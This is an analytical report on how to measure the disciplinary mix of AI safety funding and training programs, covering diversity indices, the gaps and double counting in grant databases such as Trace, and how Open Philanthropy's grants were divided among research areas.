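# Measuring the disciplinary mix of AI safety grants and trainees over time

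## What is a disciplinary mix, and how is it expressed in numbers?

A field's disciplinary mix is the share of its grants, people or papers that falls under each academic discipline. AI safety is the field of research that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or because a system pursues something its developers did not intend. The people who fund the field and train its newcomers disagree about what its mix should be. Some look mainly for specialists in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind today's AI systems. Others think the field has too few physicists, biologists, philosophers, economists and lawyers.

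Two training programs are near opposite ends of this dispute. One is MATS, a research fellowship that pairs trainees with AI safety mentors. It mostly works on empirical machine-learning projects and selects for technical ability. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that the program hired an outside firm, CodeSignal, to test applicants' general programming skill. Of those accepted, 40% had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants. One applicant's account from two years later, *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), still lists two hours for the CodeSignal test.

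PIBBSS, by contrast, set out to bring in researchers from the natural sciences, the social sciences and philosophy. Its organisers argue that researchers in these disciplines already understand much about intelligent and complex behaviour, and that people with different training will notice problems the field has neglected. The first fellowship, in 2022, had 20 fellows, and by PIBBSS's own rough count none came from computer science.

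Neither program takes an absolute position. MATS lists physics alongside computer science and mathematics as a suitable research background. PIBBSS acknowledges that some of its fellows needed more machine learning than it taught them, and it planned to give more weight to prior exposure for projects close to current AI systems. The programs therefore disagree about proportions, and about the value of adding one more machine-learning researcher, which depends on how many the field already has. Rocket and colleagues make a similar point about research styles, arguing that MATS, with about 60 trainees in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers, could unintentionally shift the whole field's composition.

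### The field, its funders and its training programs

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained model. Evaluations researchers build tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour in models, and control researchers study how to limit the damage a model could do even if it were working against its users. Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check. Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, and governance covers the laws, institutions and company policies around AI.

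The boundaries of the field are contested. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 conference papers and found that safety and AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as social bias, form two largely separate literatures. Including ethics in a count could easily change the measured mix.

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It supports the nonprofit Redwood Research, which runs on a $36 million grant, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. The field also gets money from employees of the leading AI companies, the OpenAI Foundation, and the technology investors Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, according to Chen (2026) in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. The UK government's AI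 Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which has £27 million from a coalition of public and private backers. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the project's first 60 grants. AISI writes that progress "won't come from one discipline alone". The AI Safety Fund is smaller, and its latest cohort of 11 grantees shares a little over $5 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

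Most training programs are fellowships lasting a few months, with a mentor and a project. MATS is the best-known technical program. GovAI runs governance fellowships, and its most recent winter fellows came from various academic disciplines, according to its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026). SPAR matches mentees to technical and policy projects, of which there were 137 in spring 2026. The programs differ greatly in size. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of 647 alumni, includes 218 from MATS, 118 from GovAI and 31 from PIBBSS, so any pooled count of trainees will reflect MATS much more than PIBBSS.

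### Research area and background

A research area is what a project studies. A background is the discipline in which a person trained or worked before entering AI safety. Each is a poor proxy for the other, though people often use them that way.

Einar Urdshals, whose biography appears in ERA's *Our Fellows*, the alumni page of another fellowship, took a doctorate in theoretical physics and then worked on interpretability and agent foundations. A database organised by topic would list this work under interpretability, beside that of any computer scientist, with no record of the physics training. Conversely, a computer scientist who writes about licensing rules for AI developers adds to governance research without adding a lawyer or a political scientist to the field.

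Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, show that tracking a topic alone can miss changes in which disciplines work on it. They took 101,919 AI papers from 2014 to 2024, inferred each author's discipline from earlier publications, and trained a classifier to identify sentences about ethical or societal concerns. The proportion of such sentences fluctuated with no clear trend, but the share of them written by teams of only computer scientists and engineers rose from 49.0% in 2014 to 71.2% in 2024. The study covers AI papers in general, and AI safety may have behaved differently, but there is no obvious reason why the same thing could not happen there.

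Most of the available data track only the topic. SPAR tags its projects by research area, and Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* codes projects from four fellowships by research theme. Funders sometimes mix disciplines and topics in one list. The Alignment Project's priorities, as reproduced in ResearchConnect's *AISI Alignment Project*, include disciplines such as economic theory and cognitive science alongside topics such as interpretability and benchmark design, which people from any discipline can work on. An economist working on interpretability fits under two of those headings, so it would be hard to say what the shares of grants under each heading measure.

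### What to count

Each discipline's share also depends on whether the unit is dollars, grants, people or papers. In an invented example, a funder makes ten grants worth $10 million in total, and everyone agrees on each recipient's discipline.

| Discipline | Grants | Dollars | Share of grants | Share of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 4 | $8.0m | 40% | 80% |
| Economics | 2 | $1.0m | 20% | 10% |
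| Philosophy | 2 | $0.5m | 20% | 5% |
| Law | 2 | $0.5m | 20% | 5% |

In this table, computer science receives four-fifths of the funding, but most grants go to other disciplines. The disciplinary mix depends on whether we count money or grants.

Real grants vary at least this much. Redwood's $36 million is about seven times what the AI Safety Fund's 11 grantees received in total, yet it counts as a single grant. Measuring by dollars also introduces a bias, because some kinds of research cost more. The UK government announced Alignment Project grants of up to £1 million alongside up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and machine-learning experiments will probably use more of those credits than philosophy will. A dollar share therefore partly reflects the price of computing. It is a good measure of a funder's priorities but a worse measure of which disciplines the researchers come from.

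Counting people avoids the price problem but can count the same person twice. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, 139 of the 647 alumni (21.5%) had done more than one fellowship, so adding up the class lists of several programs overstates the number of trainees and gives extra weight to the disciplines that repeat fellows come from. A simple headcount also gives a half-time researcher the same weight as a full-time one, while a count of full-time equivalents (FTE) treats two half-time people as one. Papers usually have several authors, so a paper count needs a rule for mixed teams. Markus and colleagues reserve the computer-science label for teams in which every author has it, so one sociologist among ten engineers moves the whole paper into another category.

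### The effective number of fields

A list of shares is awkward to compare across years or programs, and for that reason researchers often boil it down to one figure. The effective number of fields is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

D = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Here p₁ is the share of the first field, p₂ that of the second, and so on. The sum in the denominator is the chance that two random picks come from the same field. Economists call this sum the Herfindahl index and use it to measure how concentrated a market is, while political scientists use its inverse to count parties, as *Beyond species-area curves* (2026) points out.

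In *Entropy and diversity*, Jost explains why the inverse is the better number to report. If there are D fields of equal size, each has a share of 1/D, the squares sum to D × 1/D² = 1/D, and the inverse is D. For unequal shares, the inverse is the number of equal fields that would be just as concentrated. With four fields at 25% each, the squares sum to 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25, and D is 4.0. With shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10%, they sum to 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, and D is about 1.9, so these four fields are about as concentrated as two equal ones. The invented grants above have a D of 3.6 by count and 1.5 by dollars.

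D does not depend on which field is largest. A program with 70% philosophers and 10% machine-learning specialists also scores 1.9, so the figure is of little use without the shares. Squaring also gives the large fields most of the weight. If the 70/10/10/10 split changes to 70/15/14/1, D falls only from 1.92 to 1.88. This is a drawback in a dispute that is largely about neglected disciplines. Jost prefers a related measure, the exponential of Shannon entropy, which weights each field exactly by its frequency and gives about 2.6 for the 70/10/10/10 case.

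A more serious weakness is that the answer depends on the coding scheme, which is the list of categories and the rules for assigning cases to them. Jost proves that splitting every category into two equal halves always doubles the effective number. Splitting only the largest category has nearly the same effect here. Dividing the 70% into "machine learning" and "other computer science" at 35% each raises D from 1.9 to 3.6, although nobody has joined or left. Wang and Schneider (2018), in *Consistency and validity of interdisciplinarity measures*, make the same point about academic publishing, where one standard list has around 40 categories and another about 250. The finer list can make the same research look more interdisciplinary.

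For example, the organisers of PIBBSS's first cohort sorted their 20 fellows into seven groups of roughly 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, which gives an effective number of 5.6. Combining physics, biology and chemistry as natural science, and economics with computational social science, lowers the effective number to 3.5 for the same 20 people.

### Distances between fields

The formula also assumes that every pair of fields is completely different, because it uses only the sizes of the categories. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) observes that most older diversity indices share this assumption. A group split evenly between computer science and statistics has an effective number of 2.0, and so does a group split evenly between computer science and law, though hardly anyone would call them equally diverse. Much of modern machine learning is statistics done on large computers, and about 30% of machine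 learning's citations come from statistical disciplines, according to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026).

Rafols and Meyer (2009), in *Diversity and network coherence as indicators of interdisciplinarity*, separate three things that people mean by diversity: how many categories there are (variety), how evenly the cases spread over them (balance), and how different the categories are from one another (disparity). The effective number covers variety and balance. To bring in disparity they use the Rao-Stirling measure, which Rao proposed in 1982 for mathematical biology and Stirling recommended in 2007 for science and technology, according to *Journal Maps, Interactive Overlays, and the Measurement of Interdisciplinarity* (2013). It multiplies the shares of each pair of fields by the distance between them and adds up the results:

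Δ = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

The distance dᵢⱼ runs from 0 for identical fields to 1 for fields with nothing in common. If computer science lies 0.2 from statistics and 0.9 from law, an even split between computer science and statistics gives Δ = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and an even split between computer science and law gives 0.45. *How to partition diversity* (2014) describes a similarity-based version of effective numbers, which here equals 1/(1 − Δ). It gives 1.1 fields for the first group and 1.8 for the second, where the simple formula gave 2.0 for both.

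Using distances also removes most of the splitting problem. If "machine learning" and "other computer science" are only 0.05 apart, and every other pair is at the maximum distance of 1, dividing the 70% group raises the effective number from 1.92 to 1.97. Rafols and Meyer give a real example in which nanoscience joined a standard list of journal categories. The new category was only 0.035 from an existing materials-science category, so it could add very little to anyone's score.

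However, somebody has to supply the distances, and the result depends on them. Rafols and Meyer call the choice "inevitably value laden". van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, objects that there are many ways to derive similarities from the same data and that picking one is ad hoc. Whether a measure allows for overlap can also change the result greatly. van Dam found that American industry diversified from about 10 industries in 1850 to around 80 in 1960, as measured by an entropy-based effective number. A measure that discounts industries for employing people in the same occupations fell steadily from 1900 and ranged between 4 and 10 over the whole period.

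In AI safety, choosing the distances between disciplines would probably revive the original disagreement. Someone who values physicists for their mathematics will place physics close to machine learning, which makes a cohort of physicists and programmers look narrow, while someone who thinks physicists bring a different way of looking at complex systems will place it further away. Distances based on citations between journals are at least independent of this disagreement, but they describe literatures rather than people, and someone who trained in a discipline may have kept its methods and dropped its subject matter, or the reverse.

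### Shares and amounts

The shares in a mix must add up to 100%, so none of them can change alone. If the invented funder made one more computer-science grant of $10 million, law would drop from 5% of the dollars to 2.5%, even though its funding stayed the same. If the budget instead grew to $40 million the next year, with $1 million for law, law's share would halve even though its funding doubled.

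In the societal research that Markus and colleagues studied, teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars, but no natural scientists, wrote 25.7% of the societal sentences in 2014 and 3.8% in 2024. Their share fell sharply, but if the total number of such sentences grew more than about sevenfold over the decade, these teams wrote more of them in 2024 than in 2014.

AI safety funding has also been growing. The Alignment Project grew from just over £15 million at its launch to £27 million, and Stan reported in September 2026 that a further wave of money was waiting on the stock-market listings of AI companies. Anthropic has since listed. A lawyer looking for a grant will care mostly about the amount of money going to law. Someone worried that machine-learning specialists set the field's agenda has more reason to look at each discipline's share of the total. In a growing field,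 the amount going to a discipline can easily rise while its share falls.

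## What do public grant databases record and leave out?

Most foundations that fund AI safety publish a list of their grants. A typical record gives the grant's title, recipient organisation, focus area, amount and date, but not its academic discipline. Anyone who wants to know the discipline has to infer it, usually from the title. In Open Philanthropy's list, a University of Texas grant for "Research on AI Safety and Computational Complexity Theory" clearly belongs to theoretical computer science, and a University of Illinois grant for "Zero-knowledge Proofs for Secure AI Audits" to cryptography. Most titles are less helpful and name a topic, such as AI benchmarks, or only an organisation or laboratory.

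The focus area is too broad to show a grant's discipline. Of 25 records that appear together in the list, 24 have the focus area "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", including an initiative on chip export controls and prizes for a hackathon. Three of the 25 are general-support grants, which fund an organisation as a whole rather than a named project. They account for $8.7 million of the $27.9 million in this small sample, or 31%. One of them gave the research group Epoch AI $4.1 million, and the record doesn't show how much of that paid for economists and how much for programmers.

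The recipient field usually lists a university without the department. An individual's name would be more useful, because readers could look up what that person studied. But in 2023 Open Philanthropy stopped including individuals' names on most grant pages and removed some from older pages, according to its *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages*. This protects privacy, but it also hides the backgrounds that matter most here, since many grants to individuals pay for a move into AI safety from another career.

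EA Funds, a group of charitable funds that makes many small grants, also publishes project summaries, which give a coder more information than titles alone. Its managers used to write reports explaining each decision but, according to *EA Funds has a public grants database*, found them too time-consuming.

### Trace

In August 2026 Manifund, a crowdfunding platform for charitable projects, combined many of these lists into a database called Trace. At launch it covered $2.8 billion and over 4,500 grants from over 700 funders to over 1,800 recipients, with records going back to 2003, according to *Announcing Trace*. By November 1 it had grown to $3.5 billion and over 4,900 grants, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The dollar total rose by a quarter but the number of grants by only about 9%, so a few large entries probably account for much of the increase.

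Manifund lists 23 working sources for Trace and collects data from most of them automatically. They include the grant lists of Coefficient Giving, EA Funds and Schmidt Sciences, the archived website of the bankrupt FTX Future Fund, and US nonprofits' tax filings. The UK's AI Security Institute is the only government funder among them. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the UK research councils, which pay for much of university computer science, have no entries of their own.

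For funders that don't report their donations, Manifund enters its own guesses and marks them as estimates. This is reasonable for measuring total funding, but an estimated lump sum has no title or recipient to code by discipline. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which pools money from several donors for urgent projects, is an extreme case. Trace lists $47 million for it but itemises only 9%. Leaving out the other 91% gives the fund's grantees too little weight in the disciplinary mix, while allocating it in proportion to the itemised grants assumes that the unlisted grants have a similar mix of disciplines.

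Trace can also divide its total by cause area, the problem a donor wants to address, such as AI safety or animal welfare. AI assigns most of these tags, and Manifund warns that they may be inaccurate. Even if the tags were accurate, they would be a weaker guide to discipline than research areas are, because interpretability and export controls both come under AI safety. Sorting grants by research area takes another round of coding, which one analyst has done by hand for Open Philanthropy's grants.

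Some of Trace's records come from the Donations List Website, which Vipul Naik began in 2017 to track gifts by foundations and individuals, mostly in the effective altruism and rationality communities. Before the site's formal launch, Rice, one of its contributors, described its tagging as somewhat ad hoc in *Donations List Website tutorial and request for feedback*. Rice wrote that the same cause could appear under different names and that the hierarchy of causes was "a mess". Updates followed no fixed schedule, which affects coverage too, since a donor whose page is out of date appears to have stopped giving. Naik may have fixed some of this since, but at Naik's request Manifund still warns that the data are preliminary and not completely vetted.

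### Adding up the money before and after Trace

An earlier estimate comes from Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025. McAleese picked out the AI safety grants from the public grant lists of Open Philanthropy and other funds and added them up by year. The definition of AI safety covered research on reducing risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks, and excluded work on the labour market, fairness, privacy, ethics and disinformation. Economists, lawyers and sociologists are more likely to work on the excluded subjects, so this narrow definition probably makes the field look more technical.

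McAleese's total for 2024 was $111.2 million, of which Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million (57%). The table shows these figures alongside Manifund's for 2025 and 2026. The totals for those two years are sums of Manifund's rows, with no adjustment for their partial overlap.

| Funder ($ millions) | 2024 (McAleese) | 2025 (Manifund) | 2026, expected (Manifund) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | 63.6 | 409 | 1,000 |
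| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 13.2 | 35 | 64 |
| US National Science Foundation | 10.0 | – | – |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | 9.9 | – | – |
| Future of Life Institute | 5.0 | – | – |
| Long-Term Future Fund and successor | 4.0 | 1.2 | 4 |
| AI Safety Fund | 3.0 | – | – |
| Manifund | 1.5 | 6 | 8 |
| Longview Philanthropy | – | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | – | 30 | 100 |
| AISTOF | – | 15 | 40 |
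| Schmidt Sciences | – | 10 | 20 |
| OpenAI Foundation | – | 0 | 250 |
| Astralis Foundation | – | – | 100 |
| Others | 1.0 | – | 66 |
| Total | 111.2 | about 566 | about 1,850 |

The totals in the two columns suggest that funding rose fivefold in 2025. Much of that growth is real, but the columns count different funders. McAleese's table has no row for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, or for Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation, while Manifund's has no row for the NSF. If someone coded both columns by discipline, the share going to university computer scientists could appear to fall merely because the NSF is missing from Manifund's table. For the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, McAleese counted only the giving that went to AI safety, while Manifund uses the fund's overall total.

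Even the total for a single year is quite uncertain. A reader of McAleese's post had earlier estimated the 2024 total at $189 million, using projections for several funders and adding $30 million for AI companies and $20 million for a UK government taskforce. The 2026 column consists largely of forecasts, which change quickly. A mid-year edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecast $350 million from Longview and $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, while the November edition lists $200 million and $64 million.

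### Late and unpublished grants

McAleese's figure of $63.6 million for Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants now looks far too low. The organisation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, says in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million that year to technical AI safety, security and field-building (recruiting, training or supporting researchers). Part of the gap arises because McAleese was counting research and may have left out some security and field-building grants. Timing probably explains a good deal of it too. McAleese analysed the 2024 grants in January 2025, and grants typically take up to a few months to enter the database, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. Some take longer because the recipient wants to make its own announcement.

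The lag is much more serious in 2026 because the grants have become so large. By November 1, the two public lists that Manifund uses for Coefficient's AI grants showed 88 grants for the year, worth $287 million, but Coefficient Giving says it committed $352 million in August alone. Three grants missing from the lists total over $240 million: $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research; more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research; and $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. The first two go to technical research groups and the third recruits mathematicians, so a breakdown based on the November lists would understate technical work, especially mathematics.

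Records for past years also keep changing. Manifund counted 226 Coefficient grants for 2025 in its mid-year edition and 232 in November. Between those counts, the 2025 total on one of the two lists fell from $97 million to $85 million within a few weeks. Manifund attributes this drop to changes in the dates or categories of grants. Anyone publishing a disciplinary breakdown should therefore give the date they downloaded the data.

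Tax filings arrive even later, and can take from six months to two years after filing to reach Candid, a US nonprofit that compiles data on foundations, according to its *Grants data fact sheet*. Foundations that appear in the data only through their filings will be missing from the latest years, so funders whose websites are easy to collect from will be overrepresented in those years. This alone gives Coefficient's preferences more weight in the data for recent years.

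Open Philanthropy published almost all of its grants but withheld some to protect grantees from hostile governments, to respect requests for privacy, or to avoid helping the opponents of people working on contentious political issues. A lobbying campaign on AI regulation is more likely to need secrecy than a study of neural networks, so lawyers and policy specialists probably make up a larger share of the unpublished grantees than of the published ones. This bias is in the opposite direction from that of the late 2026 grants, and it will remain after the database fills up.

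Funders that don't disclose their grants have a similar effect. Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, but the only figure it publishes for any single fund is that its Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations in nine months. It also runs a private fund on digital minds, a subject likely to involve philosophers. Astralis publishes no totals on its website and concentrates on AI governance and international cooperation in Europe and Asia. If their unlisted grants follow these interests, the public records show too little philosophy, law and political science. Two anonymous donors were also on the tentative list of backers for Lightcone Commons, a new joint grant round. A study of disciplines can do without their names, but it needs the list of recipients, which Lightcone had not published by November 1.

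Public databases also omit some small grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, which was part of EA Funds until it closed in August 2026, made 823 grants worth $35.5 million by its own payout chart, but the public database has 700, worth $30.6 million. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that gives rapid grants of up to $20,000, reported 1,181 of them, while its public list showed 851. The missing grants hardly affect a breakdown by dollars, but they could matter a lot in a breakdown by number of grants, since BlueDot's rapid grants alone outnumber Coefficient's 2025 grants by about five to one. The recipients of these small grants might be mostly programmers or might come from many disciplines, and an incomplete list is poor evidence either way.

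### Money counted twice

AI safety funders often give to one another. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, according to McAleese. McAleese subtracted those transfers from Open Philanthropy's total before adding the two funders' totals. The NSF program's funding is harder to separate from Open Philanthropy's, because $5 million of the program's planned $20 million over two years also came from Open Philanthropy.

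More recent examples are larger. In 2025 Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million in general support over three years, and BlueDot now also makes grants. AISTOF pays some of its grants through Manifund, and both AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences contribute to the UK's Alignment Project. Trace lists all of these bodies as funders. Manifund acknowledges such repeats in its bulletin and says they shouldn't substantially change the big picture, which is probably true of the total.

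Grants can also be counted twice because Coefficient Giving mostly recommends grants for other bodies to pay, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The same grant can therefore appear in both Coefficient's database and the payer's tax filing. Trace collects both kinds of record, so it has to match them, even though their titles and dates may differ.

The direction of the bias depends on how the coder classifies the transfer to a regranter, an organisation that passes money on in smaller grants. Suppose a foundation gives $10 million to a regranter, which gives $8 million to machine learning and $2 million to law. The foundation also grants $5 million directly to each discipline. Law receives $7 million of the $20 million total, or 35%. If the coder also files the $10 million transfer under machine learning, because most of the regranter's projects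 are technical, law's share falls to $7 million of $30 million, or 23%. Leaving the transfer unclassified would avoid the error only if the regranter publishes its own grants. Otherwise, the $10 million is missing from the disciplinary mix.

### Companies, universities and governments

Grant databases leave out the safety research that AI companies fund from their own budgets. McAleese estimated this spending by multiplying the size of each company's safety team by a typical salary, then doubling the result to cover computing, offices and other costs. The doubling is a rule of thumb based on two nonprofits whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wages. The estimate for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. McAleese assumed that Anthropic had 164 employees, so the estimate is now badly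 out of date.

Company safety teams work on their companies' own models and probably consist mainly of machine-learning specialists, so grant data would understate machine learning's share of the field. For example, if 60% of McAleese's $111.2 million had gone to machine learning, adding $32 million of company research would raise the share to 69%. NVIDIA has also promised computing worth $250 million over five years for UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. Manifund's funder table omits this computing, which will mostly benefit people who run large experiments.

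University research is the hardest gap to estimate. McAleese estimated that academic funders contribute between $220,000 and $64 million a year, depending on how much loosely related work is included. The best guess was about $1 million, plus $10 million from the NSF. Much of the disputed money funds computer scientists who work on subjects such as robustness and transparency and may never call their work AI safety, so counting them would make the field look more technical.

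Other unlabelled grants would shift the mix in the opposite direction. The Packard Foundation gave $450,000 in 2025 and 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading scientists discuss how to reduce risks from AI. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* shows one grant filed under democracy, rights and governance and the other under "Special Initiatives". Even Open Philanthropy filed a $200,000 AI safety conference under a general heading for building capacity on global catastrophic risks, so a search restricted to its AI focus area would miss it. Government programs can also be broader. The UK institute chose 20 projects, absent from McAleese's 2024 table, on the risks of AI in settings such as financial markets, healthcare and energy grids. AI Security Institute's *Grants* lists collaboration across disciplines as an objective.

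Which of these effects is larger depends on how AI safety is defined. Under McAleese's narrow definition, the missing academic money is probably mostly for computer science, because the definition excludes most social research. A wider definition would include both computer science and social research, and the public records provide no basis for guessing the proportions.

### Applications that failed

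Grant databases list only successful applications, which makes the disciplinary mix hard to explain. If 5% of a fund's grants go to lawyers, lawyers might be 5% of applicants and succeed as often as everyone else, or they might be 20% and succeed far less often. In the first case, a funder who wants more lawyers should recruit more of them to apply. In the second, it should look at how its reviewers judge legal work.

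Funders reject enough applications that leaving them out matters. In 2026, grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed at Manifund, funded 33 of 581 applications in a $1 million round. Acceptance rates can also vary widely within one fund. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 19% of proposals in one 2021 round and 54% in another. Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research, so there is often no pool of applicants to compare them with.

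The list of grantees can also change after the announcement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund cut the total it recommended in its main 2026 round from $64.6 million to $63.1 million within weeks and publicly withdrew one recommendation. After FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, many recipients had to return grants made in the preceding three months. McAleese therefore left out everything after August 1 of that year, and anyone using the archived FTX list in Trace would need to check which grants the recipients kept.

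## How has grant money been divided among research areas?

In October 2024 an analyst from outside Open Philanthropy spent a few hours sorting the organisation's AI safety grants by research area. The analyst kept only the grants in the focus area "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" and divided them into policy and non-policy. They then gave each non-policy grant a label such as evaluations, interpretability or field-building, using "multiple" or "other" when nothing else fitted. They based most labels on the grant's title alone and warned that some were definitely wrong. Finally, they merged the labels into five clusters: empirical work, theory, forecasting and evaluating, field-building, and other.

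By this count, Open Philanthropy made $28 million of technical safety grants in the first ten months of 2024, and 68% of the money went to evaluations and benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for measuring what a model can do). Other technical grants came to about $9 million, or $10.8 million at a full-year rate. The comparable figures were $62.1 million for 2022 and $43.4 million for 2023, so this other technical funding seemed to have fallen by more than 80% in two years.

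The 2024 total is so small that a few wrong labels could change the shares noticeably. Open Philanthropy lists a 2025 grant of $3.6 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for "AI Trends and Impacts Research". A coder could reasonably label this policy research, which would exclude it from the technical total, or forecasting, which would include it. A grant of that size would be 13% of the analyst's total for 2024.

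### Grants missing from the 2024 count

One of Open Philanthropy's grantmakers replied that $28 million was a modest underestimate. Two months of the year remained, and the website did not yet list some approved grants, so the figure was not directly comparable with those for 2022 and 2023.

The analyst's projection turned out to be more than a modest underestimate. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, wrote that Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research projects in 2024, including roughly $25 million for evaluations, in the form of better benchmarks of what AI agents can do. The other half was 60% below the 2022 level, whereas the projection had implied a fall of 83%.

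If the two counts cover the same kinds of grants, about $22 million was missing from the database in October, and nearly three-quarters of it was for work other than benchmarks. The benchmark grants came largely from a single request for proposals, which may be why so many were already recorded. The missing grants were not a random sample of the year's grants, so scaling up ten months of data gave the wrong shares as well as the wrong total.

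Berger also warned that Open Philanthropy's grants database was becoming a less accurate record of its work, because it generally left out grants that the organisation recommended to donors other than Good Ventures, its main funder. These donors supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024. That share covers all causes, and the organisation's first pooled fund was for lead poisoning, so the share of AI safety funding missing from the database may have been smaller.

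The fall was real. Berger wrote that spending had been too slow, partly because Open Philanthropy struggled to hire qualified senior people and partly because its earlier technical grants had been disappointing. Peter Favaloro, who took over technical safety grants in late 2024, also said that a shortage of grantmakers had held the work back, and that staff had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. With so few people making grants, one large request for proposals can easily dominate a year's figures. The 68% is therefore weak evidence that Open Philanthropy considered all the research areas and decided to put two-thirds of its money into evaluations.

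### Training grants and the focus-area filter

Another reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy funds much technical safety training under a different heading, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. The analyst's filter removed all of these grants. One recipient, ARENA, teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want to work on alignment. It received about $1.04 million in January 2025, after an earlier grant in July 2024, according to *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)*, a Longterm Wiki page that copies the funder's records. The London Initiative for Safe AI received $1.6 million in general support under the same heading.

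The headings only loosely match the type of work. Open Philanthropy filed bootcamps run by ML4Good, another training organisation, under Potential Risks from Advanced AI, where the analyst's filter would catch them. It filed an $885,000 grant to the University of Texas at Austin, titled "AI Safety Research", under a third heading, Global Catastrophic Risks, so the filter would miss some research as well as training.

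If the training grants under the other heading came to $10 million in 2024, adding them to the analyst's $28 million would cut the share for evaluations from 68% to 50%, although spending on evaluations would stay at $19 million. Field-building would have a much larger share. This matters because training money has no research area of its own, and its effect on the disciplinary mix depends on whom the programs admit.

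### Do evaluations make AI safer?

The analyst also divided the technical grants into "direct" work, which aims to make systems safer today, and "investment", whose benefits come later. Interpretability, control and theory counted as direct, while evaluations, forecasting and training counted as investment. Most of the money therefore went to investment, and the analyst concluded that very few grants were directly about making AI systems aligned or controllable.

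Open Philanthropy's grantmaker disputed this conclusion. The grantmaker agreed that evaluations do not create new techniques for making AI safer, but argued that they can show people what a model can do and how quickly its abilities are growing. This could persuade developers to adopt safeguards that take time or money. The analyst worried that people might learn exactly when a dangerous system had arrived and then do nothing.

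The headline result depends on whether evaluations count as investment or direct work, and grant records cannot settle that disagreement. Direct work received at most 32% of the money if evaluations are investment, and at least 68% if they are direct work. Including the missing training grants would raise investment's share under either classification. The second reader's correction therefore supports the analyst's conclusion about investment, although it weakens the figure for evaluations.

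Open Philanthropy's own leaders, Berger and Oehlsen, later divided the work into visibility, safeguards and capacity in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. Visibility includes evaluations, forecasting and journalism. Safeguards include interpretability and national policy work, and capacity includes training. They wrote that evaluations can help identify risks but that safeguards are needed to reduce them, which is fairly close to the analyst's view. Their scheme also doesn't separate policy from technical work, so its totals would not be comparable with the 2024 count.

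None of these schemes is much use for measuring disciplines, and evaluations may be the least informative category. Open Philanthropy gave $18,548 to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, for a dashboard of AI's biological capabilities, and $70,000 to Epoch AI to improve FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. These projects need biologists and mathematicians as well as programmers, but anyone classifying grants by research area would label both as evaluations.

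### The 2025 request for proposals

Open Philanthropy used a much finer list of topics for its next large round of technical grants. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) described 21 research areas in five clusters. The funder expected to spend roughly $40 million on them in five months. It starred its favourite areas and put a dagger next to those for which it would set a high bar.

| Cluster | Areas | Starred | High bar |
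|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 21 | 8 | 3 |

Half of the starred areas are in adversarial machine learning, where one team tries to make a model behave safely while another looks for inputs that make it misbehave. Model transparency, which is mostly interpretability, has the most areas, but only one is starred. That area applies interpretability to practical tasks such as steering a model or finding inputs that make it fail.

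Nearly all of this work requires people who can run experiments on language models. The theoretical study of why models generalise well or badly would also suit mathematicians and physicists, and philosophers could contribute to "conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI", though this was one of the areas with a high bar. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list favoured areas its grant evaluators knew well. A funder whose evaluators mostly come from machine learning could therefore end up asking for machine-learning projects without deciding to exclude other disciplines.

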